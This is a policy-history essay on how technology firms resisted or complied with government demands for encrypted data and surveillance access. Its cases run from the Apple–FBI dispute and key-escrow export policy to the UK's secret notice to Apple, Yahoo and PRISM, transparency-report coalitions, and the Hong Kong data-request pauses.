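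The companies that signed briefs supporting Apple had some reasons not to. They were opposing investigators of a mass shooting, and sheriffs, police chiefs, prosecutors and families of the victims filed briefs for the government, according to EPIC's *Apple v. FBI*. Competitors may also have resented Apple's privacy marketing. Prosecutors quoted a claim from Apple's website, "Unlike our competitors, Apple cannot bypass your passcode", and a defeat for Apple would have damaged that selling point. Many rivals signed anyway, which suggests that they took the precedent seriously. But a few days of criticism is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a defence contract, and some customers probably liked the companies better for signing.

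One company's compliance could still have hurt the others, though slowly and through the courts. Prosecutors cited Apple's compliance with earlier orders as evidence that such orders were normal. If small companies had quietly complied, as the trade associations predicted, the government could have cited their compliance against the large ones too. This effect is weaker than losing a contract to a rival, because a judge can decide that earlier compliance proves nothing, as Orenstein in effect did.

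### How the case ended

Judge Pym had scheduled a hearing for 22 March. The day before, the government told her that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. On 28 March it reported that the FBI had the data and no longer needed Apple, and asked her to cancel the order. No court had ruled on Apple's objections to the order. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed by poor FBI* (2018) reported that the phone held only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot.

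The Brooklyn case ended in much the same way. In April, the government told the court that someone had supplied the passcode (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*). Other judges could adopt or ignore Orenstein's reasoning, and the government was free to make the same request again.

Two years later, the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General examined whether the FBI had misled Congress and the courts by claiming that it needed Apple's help to unlock the phone. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) cleared the officials who had made the claim, finding that the FBI had no way into the phone when they spoke and that they believed what they said.

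But the search for alternatives had been poor. The FBI unit responsible for getting evidence from phones had not asked its partners to check with outside vendors. The head of a second unit, which handled classified hacking tools, began calling vendors only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the government went to court. He already knew that one vendor had done almost 90% of the work needed to open this model of phone. He asked it to finish, and it offered a possible method on 16 March, the day after Apple told the court that the government had not shown it needed Apple's help.

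The head of the first unit told investigators that he had been frustrated that the case against Apple could not continue, and had asked his colleague why he had brought in a vendor. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, described the phone as the "poster child" for the bureau's wider campaign over encryption. She had worried that the unit chief kept quiet about a solution to win a ruling against Apple. The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had hidden an existing capability, but concluded that the unit chief may not have been interested in every possible solution.

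The digital-rights group EFF (2018), which had backed Apple, took the report as support for its suspicion that the FBI cared more about setting a legal precedent than about unlocking this phone. That is plausible for the unit chief but less clear for the FBI as a whole. Its leaders had asked more than once whether anyone had another way into the phone, and they used one when they got it, even though this ended their test case. The FBI also disputed part of the Inspector General's account, saying the vendor had developed the method on its own and there had been no delay. The Inspector General noted that this contradicted the testimony of the official who dealt with the vendor.

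The vendor also showed that Apple was not the only company that could meet the demand. No rival phone maker could replace Apple, but a specialist firm could, by finding a flaw instead of signing new software. Neither Apple nor the prosecutors knew in February that Apple could be replaced. The vendor was not part of the coalition and had no reason to care about its views.

### Did the coalition affect the outcome?

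The timing suggests that the companies' briefs had little effect. The vendor was already finishing its method in mid-February, about two weeks before the companies filed in early March. Apple benefited from delay because the vendor needed about a month, but that delay came from Apple's own decision to object. On 19 February, the court had already set the hearing date, and Orenstein also ruled before the briefs arrived.

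The government kept pressing its case after the briefs were in. It appealed against the Brooklyn ruling a few days later, and on 10 March the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016). The government gave up in California only when it had another way into the phone. It then had little choice, because its legal case depended on needing Apple's help.

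The argument that the briefs had some influence rests mostly on what might have happened if the litigation had continued. If the hearing had gone ahead, the briefs would have given the judge evidence that the order threatened more companies than Apple, which mattered to the question of burden. They might also have helped Apple through a long appeal. They may have strengthened officials who already disagreed with the FBI. Apple's final brief quoted Defense Secretary Ashton Carter saying that he was "not a believer in backdoors" and cited a newspaper report that President Obama's senior aides were divided.

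The coalition may also have made the government more reluctant to bring another such case, since it could expect the same companies to oppose it. But the government already knew which companies supported Apple when it filed the Brooklyn appeal, which is evidence against this.

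## Encryption laws, export licences and threats to leave a market

In 2016 the FBI needed help from one company, but a government that wants broader access to encrypted data usually has to deal with many, because customers who distrust one product can switch to another. In the 1990s the US tried to win companies over with easier export licences. In 2023 several messaging companies objected to a planned UK law on scanning private messages, and some said they would leave the country rather than obey it. In 2025 the UK served a secret order on Apple alone.

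### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave investigators a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, the secret number needed to unscramble a call. Two federal agencies would each hold part of that key, an arrangement called key escrow (Congressional Research Service, *Encryption Technology*, 2001). An investigator with a court order could get both parts and decrypt the call.

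The government had reason to worry about unregulated encryption. A classified 1992 FBI report warned that it would create an "electronic sanctuary" for criminals, according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. Escrow would give ordinary people strong encryption, and the police would still need a court order to decrypt it. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, raised the main objection before the Senate in 1996, arguing that democracies occasionally elect very bad people, and that such a government could use the same technology to watch everyone who opposed it.

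Private buyers were free to ignore the chip, so the government tried to create a market for it. It promised to buy many of AT&T's Clipper phones, at over $1,000 each, in return for the company's cooperation. The cryptographer Matt Blaze's *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device* reports that the government was the only major customer and that most of its phones sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

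In the divide-and-conquer model, the first company's acceptance leaves the others with nothing to gain by refusing. AT&T's acceptance didn't have this effect, because rivals could still sell phones without the chip and few private customers wanted one with it. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze recalls critics asking why criminals would use a system that the government had announced it could decrypt. Blaze also showed in 1994 that a user could make the chip encrypt a call without giving investigators what they needed to find the right key.

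### Easier export licences for key recovery

The administration then promoted key recovery, a broader term for systems that let someone other than the user obtain a decryption key. In a common design, the software encrypts a second copy of the message's key so that a "recovery agent" can decrypt it, and attaches that copy to the message. This is useful to companies for stored files, because employees lose keys, but much less useful for messages in transit, which they can usually resend.

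US law allowed encryption of any strength at home but generally barred exporting products with keys longer than 40 bits. In January 1997, breaking a 40-bit key took three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same attack on a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years. Most US companies did not want to make separate products for home and abroad, so the export limit also weakened what they sold at home.

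On 1 October 1996 the administration offered exporters two years, starting in January 1997, to build key recovery into their products, as CNET's *Computer alliance supports encryption policy* (1996) reported. Companies that committed to doing so could meanwhile export 56-bit products without key recovery. Products with key recovery could use keys of any length.

Eleven organisations announced the Key Recovery Alliance the next day. Business Wire's *High-Tech Leaders Join Forces to Enable International Strong Encryption* (1996) lists Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Sun Microsystems, the security company RSA and the parcel carrier UPS among them. Apple's chief technology officer said that the company "recognizes and supports the need for key recovery". In December the alliance announced 29 new members, including America Online, Compaq, Motorola and Novell, in a press release that Young (1996)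 circulated as *KRA_gak*.

Microsoft and Netscape, which made the leading web browsers, are on neither list, though this does not prove that they refused an invitation. Some of the industry openly opposed the policy. The trade association CCIA, which later backed Apple in 2016, called it a "top-down industrial policy being forced upon American businesses".

Companies joined the alliance for different reasons. Trusted Information Systems already sold key recovery products and would gain if everyone needed them. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, sounded more resigned, calling export controls "a fact of life" in an imperfect world. The founders stressed that their approach, unlike Clipper, could recover keys without depositing them with a third party. *NAI Back in Key Recovery Group* (1998) reported that even Network Associates, which had acquired PGP, had rejoined the alliance by late 1998.

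### Why the policy failed with so many companies signed up

The alliance was still growing in July 1998, when Boeing, Fujitsu and Verisign joined. In September 1999 the administration announced that, with some exceptions, companies would be able to export encryption with keys of any length and without key recovery. The new rules followed in January 2000.

The policy failed despite the signatures because the government needed nearly every supplier to take part. To read whatever suspects write, a government needs key recovery in almost every product they might choose, including foreign and free ones. A few companies can therefore defeat such a policy by refusing, but a joint refusal to supply an army can end when one company agrees to supply it.

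Officials conceded that strong products without key recovery already existed, but said that few people used them and that newer products with key recovery would displace them. The policy might have worked despite these gaps, because it could still have helped catch careless criminals. But it depended on customers choosing key recovery products, and companies doubted that anyone would buy encryption that the US government could unlock.

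Foreign suppliers made this problem worse. A 1997 survey by Trusted Information Systems found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 from 35 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service. At least 167 of those used strong encryption. The Economic Strategy Institute forecast in 1998 that the policy would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. That range is too wide to be a precise estimate, but it gives an idea of what was at stake for the companies lobbying Congress.

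Jarvis and Martin conclude that this argument, that key escrow would hold back the US technology industry's growth abroad, finally defeated the policy. They approached 55 people who had been involved, but only a little over a fifth agreed to be interviewed, and some of those had reputations to protect. Their conclusion is still plausible, because members of the alliance and its opponents both complained about lost sales.

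Free software posed a different problem for the government, because an export licence is no reward to someone who gives a program away. The free encryption program PGP spread around the world soon after its release. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, which prosecutors dropped in 1996 without giving a reason. But PGP had far fewer users than the commercial products the government most wanted to influence, so it probably could not have defeated the policy alone.

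Courts disagreed over challenges to the export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued after failing for several years to get permission to publish his encryption program. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the rules restricted it unconstitutionally. Another judge dismissed a similar case that year, calling the export decision a "political question". An appeals court sided with Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the government relaxed the rules. The timing suggests that the ruling may have influenced the government, but it was still contesting the case and no final ruling had required the change.

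*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, by a group of cryptographers that included Ronald Rivest and Whitfield Diffie, warned that widespread government access through key recovery could increase crime and terrorism instead of reducing them. The National Research Council had already called key escrow an unproven technology in 1996 and advised the government not to promote it aggressively. These criticisms probably mattered most because they supported the commercial argument, giving foreign customers a good reason to buy elsewhere.

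Signing up had also required little of the companies. They got easier exports immediately in exchange for products they would build later, and they could keep lobbying for looser rules in the meantime. The number of members is therefore weak evidence of how many would have gone on to give investigators reliable access.

### The messaging companies and the Online Safety Bill

In 2023 the UK Parliament was considering the Online Safety Bill, which would let the communications regulator, Ofcom, require messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material. WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient hold the keys, and the services cannot scan messages on their own servers. To comply, they would have to remove the encryption or check each message on the user's phone before encrypting it, a method known as client-side scanning.

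Ministers argued that companies should not be able to avoid protecting children through the way they design their products. The companies replied that software for scanning private messages for one kind of content could later be used to look for other kinds, and that criminals or hostile states might exploit it.

In February Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said that Signal would leave the UK if the law made it weaken its encryption. In March the head of WhatsApp, Will Cathcart, said that WhatsApp would not comply and would accept being blocked. In April the two signed an open letter with the heads of five smaller services, Element, Session, Threema, Viber and Wire. They urged the government to rethink the bill and said that global services could not weaken their security to suit individual governments. The threats came from individual companies, and the letter contained no joint promise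 to leave, so this was closer to a parallel refusal than to an agreed one.

On 6 September, as the bill reached its final stage in the House of Lords, the minister Stephen Parkinson said that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Many newspapers reported this as a retreat. The next day, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, denied that the government had changed the bill.

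Donelan was right about the text, because the bill became law in October with the power still in it. Section 121 lets Ofcom require a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material in private messages, or to use its best endeavours to develop or find such technology. The Act has no exemption for end-to-end encryption. A future government could decide that a scanning tool is good enough, and the companies would then have to repeat their threat.

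The companies still got something when the minister acknowledged in Parliament that suitable technology might not exist, because that would make an early order against WhatsApp harder to defend. It's hard to tell how much the threats contributed, since security researchers and civil-liberties groups had made the same technical objections. But the statement came after months of public threats, and the government had an obvious reason to avoid being blamed for the loss of WhatsApp. The evidence of influence is better here than for the briefs in Apple's 2016 case.

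If one messaging company had complied, the government probably still would not have got what it wanted, because suspects could have avoided that service, just as they could have avoided a Clipper phone. One company's compliance therefore could not have made the others' refusal ineffective.

### The secret notice to Apple

The UK government also has an older power under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which obliges it to build and maintain the means of helping with warrants. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance (Keenan and Basri, 2026, *The Ticker Tape*), but it can require the company to be able to remove encryption it has applied. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. It needs the Home Secretary's permission to reveal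 that the notice exists.

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that prevents Apple from reading a customer's iCloud backups, photos and notes by keeping the encryption keys on the customer's own devices. The government wanted access to the data of iCloud users worldwide, according to court documents mentioned in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

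On 21 February Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK. It told customers that the change affected ten categories of iCloud data, and that iMessage, FaceTime and fifteen other categories would stay end-to-end encrypted. It repeated that it had never built a backdoor and never would, but did not say why it was withdrawing the setting.

Apple's withdrawal of the setting in the UK was partly a refusal and partly compliance. Apple holds the keys to these files for British customers without the setting, so it can hand the files over when it receives a warrant. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, therefore writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied. But the withdrawal did not give the government access to the protected accounts of customers abroad.

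The US government objected to the worldwide demand. Tulsi Gabbard (2025), then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress on 25 February that she shared their "grave concern" about access to Americans' data. In July the *Financial Times* quoted a British official saying that the Home Office would "basically" have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand.

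In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. According to EFF (2025), this order applied only to British users. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that the US was no longer pressing the UK to withdraw it. American pressure had apparently protected Americans, and British customers lost US support once the order covered only them.

Apple's first legal challenge ended that autumn because of what the tribunal called a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second one in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice, but it did not decide whether the notice was lawful (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The parties were aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Advanced Data Protection remained unavailable to new users in the UK.

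After the ruling, a government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world should be no different. The spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep an ability it had used for years to help the police, and that elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions, not company boards. This is a strong argument against Apple making the final decision, but a weaker one for secrecy, because voters can't judge a decision the government won't admit it made.

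### How secrecy keeps companies apart

In 2016 other companies could read the order against Apple and file briefs within weeks, but they could only guess about the 2025 notice. When US Senator Ron Wyden (2025) asked large technology companies about it, Apple and Google said the law would forbid them to disclose a notice if they had received one. Meta said it had received no such order, and Google later told The Record that it had not received a demand for a backdoor.

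Denials like these give rivals some information, because a company that has received no notice is free to say so. If every other company denies having one, the silent company starts to look like a recipient. The UK government refuses to confirm or deny any notice for much the same reason. If it denied only false reports, its silence about the others would show that they were true.

But a denial helps only until the first notice arrives. A company that has received one cannot ask its rivals whether they have too, or announce that it will refuse if they refuse. It might fear that a competitor has already complied, and the competitor could not lawfully reassure it. In the assurance game, where companies refuse only if they are nearly certain the others will, this uncertainty could lead them all to comply. Secrecy can also shield a company that complies from its customers' anger, which might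 otherwise have deterred it.

Companies can still learn from what a rival does. Apple could not mention the notice, but everyone could see that it had removed a security setting in one country. The press had reported the notice two weeks earlier, so the reason was easy to guess. Without that leak, competitors would have had little to react to beyond an unexplained product change.

Even after the leak, WhatsApp struggled to help Apple. In June 2025 it applied to join the tribunal case, arguing that the notice would set a dangerous precedent for other secure services. The tribunal refused on 23 July, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action on encryption* (2025). The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty could continue with their own claim. At that stage the tribunal planned to hear both cases on "assumed facts", so the parties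 could argue about the law in public without anyone admitting that the notice existed.

The restrictions applied to more than competitors. Two members of Congress told the tribunal in 2026 that the UK had allowed Apple to brief the US Vice President and Attorney General but barred it from discussing the matter further with Congress. In effect, the UK could choose which of Apple's potential allies learned the details.

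The government did not persuade the tribunal that confirming the notice would endanger national security. Officials said they had investigated newspaper reports that cited government sources and had found no source, but they gave no details. They also did not show that the tribunal's earlier disclosures had done any harm (Administrative Court Blog, *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press*, 2026). Nine months earlier, the UK's information regulator had let the Home Office refuse to confirm or deny that the same notice existed (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The tribunal ruled nearly two years after Apple received its first notice, which may be too late to help companies coordinate a response to a demand. Much of the trial will still take place in private.

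### When a threat to leave is credible

A company has a commercial reason to leave a country if obeying its government would lose the company more business elsewhere than it would lose by leaving. Cathcart said that about 98% of WhatsApp's users lived outside the UK. If every user were worth the same, and WhatsApp could obey only by weakening the service for everyone, it would do better to leave if obeying drove away just over 2% of its users outside the UK. If a British user were worth five times as much as a foreign one, the threshold would be about 10%, which would make a threat to leave much harder to believe, though still not absurd.

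A company has less need to threaten to leave a market when it can comply there without changing its product elsewhere. Apple could remove Advanced Data Protection in the UK alone, so it had no need to threaten to stop selling iPhones there. Because the setting is off by default, probably few customers used it, and removing it did Apple little harm. But the removal also put little pressure on the British government, which gained access to data it had wanted.

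BlackBerry could satisfy governments one at a time when they threatened to exclude it. In 2010 the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India each threatened to block some of its services unless the authorities could monitor them. The company, then called Research In Motion, was losing ground to Apple and Google in North America and needed its growing markets abroad. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates called off their bans after talks with the company. In India, the company gave the authorities a way to intercept consumers' messages, but maintained that it could not decrypt corporate email because its business customers held the keys.

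BlackBerry behaved differently in 2015, when Pakistan demanded access to that corporate service. The company announced that it would leave the country, but stayed after Pakistan withdrew the demand. By then, security for businesses was most of what BlackBerry had left to sell. Pakistan was a small market, and BlackBerry could have lost customers everywhere by giving in.

Even a credible threat to leave works only if leaving would hurt the government. Millions of British voters would have noticed if WhatsApp had stopped working, and its departure would not have helped the police read anyone's messages. An AI company that threatens to stop selling to a defence ministry has less bargaining power, because few voters would notice and the ministry could replace it as soon as a rival offered a comparable model. A threat to withdraw from the whole country would be more serious, but much harder to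 believe from a company based there.

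## Coalitions for surveillance transparency reports

A company that threatens to leave a country puts its sales there at risk. In 2013, several large US internet companies took a much smaller risk by jointly asking for permission to publish how often the US government demanded their customers' data for national security investigations. They got part of what they wanted. Yahoo, one of these companies, had earlier tried alone and in secret to refuse such demands outright, and lost.

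### Yahoo's secret refusal

The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the US government order internet companies to help it monitor people it reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. On 8 November the government served Yahoo with such orders, called directives. Yahoo's lawyer replied the same day that the company would not comply unless ordered to by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on intelligence surveillance in secret.

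A Justice Department official later attached this reply to his *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (Olsen, 2008). Yahoo objected mainly on constitutional grounds, because the surveillance could catch Americans who were abroad or who wrote to someone abroad, and the Act gave judges only a narrow and late review of it. Yahoo was also worried about lawsuits. The Act protected companies that complied, but it would expire in February 2008, while a directive could last a year. Telephone companies were already being sued over their alleged part in other warrantless surveillance, and a court order would protect Yahoo from similar suits.

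On 25 April 2008 the court held that the directives were lawful and ordered Yahoo to comply "forthwith". Yahoo appealed, and said on 6 May that it would hand over nothing until the court had decided whether to suspend the order during the appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice responded with its *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2008), which sought a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week.

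At that rate, the first week of refusal would have cost Yahoo $1.75 million and the eighth week alone $224 million. Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA* reported that Yahoo's lawyers later put the total at over $25 million for the first month and over $400 million for the second. Yahoo never paid any of this. The court refused to suspend its order on 9 May, and Yahoo reported on its compliance five days later, according to the *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence*. Yahoo lost its appeal in August.

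The Justice Department later defended the threatened fine as a way to enforce a lawful court order, and NZ Herald quoted it as saying that it had sought penalties only after Yahoo had litigated. This is a reasonable defence, since a judge had by then considered and rejected Yahoo's objections. On appeal, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review also accepted that a warrant requirement would slow the collection of urgent intelligence, and wrote that Yahoo had shown no evidence of actual harm (*In re Directives Pursuant to Section 105B*, 2008). But Yahoo had little chance to find any, because the government filed documents that Yahoo's lawyers could not see, including an earlier ruling on the procedures in dispute.

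### The order in which companies joined PRISM

PRISM was the National Security Agency's programme for collecting data from US internet companies. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked slides about it. One slide (NSA, 2013) gives the date collection began at each company.

| Company | Start of collection |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 September 2007 |
| Yahoo | 12 March 2008 |
| Google | 14 January 2009 |
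| Facebook | 3 June 2009 |
| PalTalk | 7 December 2009 |
| YouTube | 24 September 2010 |
| Skype | 6 February 2011 |
| AOL | 31 March 2011 |
| Apple | October 2012 |

The dates may not be exact. Yahoo's is six weeks before the court ordered it to comply, when it was still refusing.

If the slide is right about Microsoft, the company had accepted two months before Yahoo received its directives. Yahoo's refusal still served a purpose, because the government had to get each company's data from that company. The slide doesn't show whether Apple came last because it resisted or because the government approached it late.

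Yahoo's defeat probably weakened the other companies more than Microsoft's acceptance did, because a lost challenge sets a legal precedent and quiet compliance doesn't. *U.S. threatened massive fine to force Yahoo to release data* (Timberg, 2014) reported that the government got permission to show the other companies the ruling while it pressed them to comply. Congress added to the pressure in July 2008 by replacing the expired Act with a law that contained more safeguards, so a company that refused in 2009 would have had a weaker case than Yahoo's.

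The appeal court published a censored version of its ruling in January 2009. Other companies' lawyers could read why the challenge had failed, but not which competitor had brought it. Miller first identified Yahoo as the challenger more than four years later, in *Secret Court Ruling Put Tech Companies in Data Bind* (2013). Lawyers told Miller that companies rarely fought national security demands in court but often pushed back in private negotiations. Neither customers nor competitors could see how strongly any company had resisted.

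### Why the companies acted together in 2013

The *Washington Post* reported on 6 June 2013 that PRISM collected data "directly from the servers" of nine companies. Apple replied that it had never heard of PRISM and gave no government agency direct access to its servers, according to Fortune's *Apple denies feeding customer secrets to a U.S. spy agency* (2013). The Independent's *Prism and the US internet giants* reported that Yahoo also denied giving direct access, and that Microsoft said it did not take part in any voluntary programme of this kind.

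All these denials could have been true. A company can obey a court order by sending the government particular files, without opening its servers or knowing what the agency calls the programme. But customers could not check, because the companies could not legally say how many secret orders they had received. If the orders covered only a tiny share of accounts, each company stood to gain from publishing the number.

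On 11 June Google asked the government for permission to publish its totals for national security demands. The government refused, but soon offered to let companies publish a single total that combined these with ordinary criminal demands. Apple, Facebook and Microsoft accepted, according to *Apple, Facebook, Microsoft Detail Surveillance Requests* (Schwartz, 2013). Google and Twitter refused, according to the International Business Times. Google already published its criminal requests separately, and called the combined total "a step back for users".

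The companies had split within a week, but this did very little damage. Google asked the surveillance court on 18 June to rule that it had a First Amendment right to publish separate figures. Microsoft had just accepted the government's weaker offer, but it filed a similar motion the next day. A company could accept a small concession and keep campaigning for a larger one, because its acceptance didn't give the government what it wanted from the others.

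*Tech giants named in PRISM want to see an NSA "transparency report"* (Sanchez, 2013) reports that 63 companies and advocacy groups signed a public letter to the government in July 2013. They asked for permission to publish the number of demands under each surveillance law, the number of people affected, and whether the government had asked for the content of messages. Every company on the PRISM slide except PalTalk signed the letter.

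Yahoo and Facebook filed their own motions in September, followed by LinkedIn. Apple and Dropbox supported them with amicus briefs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Motion for Declaratory Judgment of a First Amendment Right*. The government argued that terrorist organisations would learn from the figures where its agencies were concentrating their efforts. The two sides settled on 27 January 2014. The five companies withdrew their motions, and the court never decided whether the First Amendment protected publishing the figures.

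### What a reader could learn from the new figures

The settlement covered national security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval to demand records such as a customer's name and billing details. FISA orders can also require the content of messages, and usually need the surveillance court's approval.

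The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014) gave companies two ways to report national security demands. A company could give separate figures for national security letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders, in bands of 1,000 starting at 0–999, or report their combined total in bands of 250. Under either option, it could also report the number of accounts targeted, in bands of the same width.

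Facebook reported that it received 0 to 999 FISA requests for content in the first half of 2013, affecting 5,000 to 5,999 users, according to WILL's *Tech Companies Release Details On Surveillance Data*. There must have been at least one request, since users were affected, and there were at most 999, so each covered at least five users on average. But readers cannot tell whether one request covered all the users or hundreds covered a few each, who the users were, or why the government wanted their messages.

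Large changes are still visible. Google reported that FISA orders affected 2,000 to 2,999 users in the first half of 2009 and 9,000 to 9,999 in the first half of 2013 (Liedtke, 2014, *Internet firms release data on NSA requests*). The true number must have at least tripled, and it may have grown almost fivefold. However, a rise from 9,001 to 9,998 would not have shown up, because both numbers fall in the same range.

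The bands are least informative about companies that receive few or no demands. EFF pointed out that neither option let a company state that it had received no national security letters. The government's reason was that suspects would know to use a service that made such a statement, and a company that stopped making it would reveal that it had received its first order.

The settlement also made companies wait six months before publishing FISA data. It let the government make a company leave out, for two years, the first order served on a new product, so readers could not use the reports to check whether a recently launched service was under surveillance.

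### Twitter's ten-year dispute over the bands

Twitter was not a party to the settlement, but the Justice Department told the court that its terms also limited what "similarly situated companies" could publish. In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including any zeros, or much narrower bands that started at one instead of zero. The FBI replied in September that the information was classified, and Twitter sued, complaining that the government was applying the settlement's framework to it.

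In 2015 Congress wrote a slightly more generous version of the reporting bands into law. The narrowest band was now 100 wide, for companies that reported a combined total once a year, but every band still started at zero. The Ninth Circuit gave an example in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). A company with one FISA order for content, three other FISA orders and no national security letters could report each as "0 to 499". Its report would look the same as one from a company with 499 of each, or 1,497 demands in total.

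The Ninth Circuit still ruled against Twitter. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech, and held that the government had met it because exact figures could show foreign adversaries which services to avoid and which to use. The judges relied partly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers had not seen. EFF called the ruling a new low in judicial deference to national security claims. In January 2024 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal (Raymond, 2024, *US Supreme Court rejects X Corp's surveillance disclosure challenge*), by which time the figures Twitter wanted to publish were ten years old.

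The five companies could publish under the settlement while Twitter sued, but the settlement left Twitter to argue the constitutional question without them. Civil-liberties organisations filed briefs for Twitter in the Ninth Circuit, and none of its competitors did. The settlement let the five companies publish figures good enough to reassure most of their customers, so they had less reason to pay for another lawsuit, especially one that might set a bad precedent, as Yahoo's had.

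### The Global Network Initiative

Some of these companies had already made broader promises about government demands. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched the Global Network Initiative in 2008 with human-rights groups, academics and investors, after criticism of their conduct in China. Yahoo, for instance, had given Chinese authorities information that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao, who received a ten-year prison sentence in 2005.

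Members promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments make demands, for example by reading each demand narrowly and insisting on proper legal procedure. They also promise to follow applicable law, so membership does not commit a company to refuse a valid order. Independent assessors periodically examine a member's procedures and some of its past cases. The initiative's board, which includes both companies and outside groups, then decides whether the member is making a good-faith effort to apply the principles.

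This kind of review can reveal much more than a count of demands, but only if the company is allowed to discuss those demands. The Global Network Initiative (2013) joined the July letter asking for more openness. In October 2013 EFF resigned from the initiative, which it had helped found. It said it could no longer put its name to joint statements about the companies' security and internal practices when secrecy orders might prevent them from telling the other members the truth. EFF's objection would apply even if the companies were entirely sincere, because a sincere company under a secrecy order has to give the same answers as an insincere one.

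### The pause on Hong Kong's data requests

In July 2020, just after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, several companies went beyond disclosure. Facebook, Google and Twitter each said on 6 July that they would stop processing the Hong Kong authorities' requests for user data, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Facebook, WhatsApp suspending user info requests from Hong Kong govt* (2020). Apple, Microsoft and Telegram made similar announcements. The companies acted in parallel, and cautiously. Facebook said its pause was "pending further assessment" of the law, so it could resume processing requests without contradicting its announcement.

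Google soon settled on a longer-term policy. In August, Hong Kong Free Press' *Google to reject direct data requests from Hong Kong govt* (2020) relayed reports that Google would make the authorities request data through the US Justice Department, a process that could take months and already applied to mainland China.

Facebook kept to its pause for at least the rest of 2020. Its transparency report showed that it received 202 requests from Hong Kong between July and December, including one emergency request, and complied with none (Hong Kong Free Press, *Facebook refused all 202 Hong Kong govt user data requests*, 2021).

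Google, however, provided some data in response to three of the 43 requests it received in the same six months. One concerned a credible threat to someone's life, and the other two were human trafficking investigations in which a court had issued search warrants, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Gave Some Users’ Data to HK Authorities*. Google said none involved national security and that it had shared no content. It had said publicly that it would accept only requests that came through the US Justice Department, so these disclosures were exceptions. They are understandable, and a company that refuses every emergency request may do real harm.

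The exceptions became public because a journalist asked. Hong Kong Free Press sent Google an enquiry in May 2021 and published the answer in September, in *Google handed user data to Hong Kong authorities despite pledge* (2021), at least eight months after Google had handed over the data. *Hong Kong govt made 1400 requests for user data* (2021) reports that when the outlet asked about current policy in spring 2021, Facebook said its position had not changed, and Apple and Google declined to comment.

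Being slow to detect a company that breaks a joint refusal can undermine it, but in Hong Kong the delay probably did little harm, because Google's data was no substitute for Facebook's and the authorities still had 202 unanswered requests. The pause was also easier for some companies to join. Twitter had received 13 requests in the year before the law and had never complied with any, so it didn't have to change its practice.

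### Why disclosure was easier than refusal, and what it did not stop

The US government could not have ended the campaign for transparency reports by winning over one company, since each company's report was useful on its own. A company that stayed silent might even have lost customers, because after the PRISM leaks it would have seemed to be hiding something.

The companies asked for permission to publish and accepted the government's limits while they waited, so none of them had to disobey an order. Yahoo, by contrast, had to choose in 2008 between complying with an order and paying a fine that doubled every week. Companies that only want to publish can keep asking for years, as Twitter did, without being penalized.

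The government also had little reason to offer one company special terms. It wanted to limit what all of them revealed, and an exception for Google would have let every competitor argue for the same treatment.

Rival companies continued to support each other in opposing government secrecy after 2014. In September 2016, two groups of companies that included Amazon, Apple and Google filed briefs supporting Microsoft's lawsuit against orders that stopped it from telling customers about government demands.

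But the 2014 settlement changed only what companies could publish, and they still had to hand over the data. The published figures also left out whatever the government collected without asking the companies. Hsu's *Internet Giants Disclose FISA Surveillance Requests For Customer Data* relayed a journalist's warning that the National Security Agency was also tapping the communications infrastructure of companies such as Google and Yahoo under a presidential order, outside the FISA process. When the first figures came out, Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, complained that no government had promised to stop trying to hack internet companies. The companies were already responding by encrypting more of the data they stored, which each could do without the government's permission or help from competitors.

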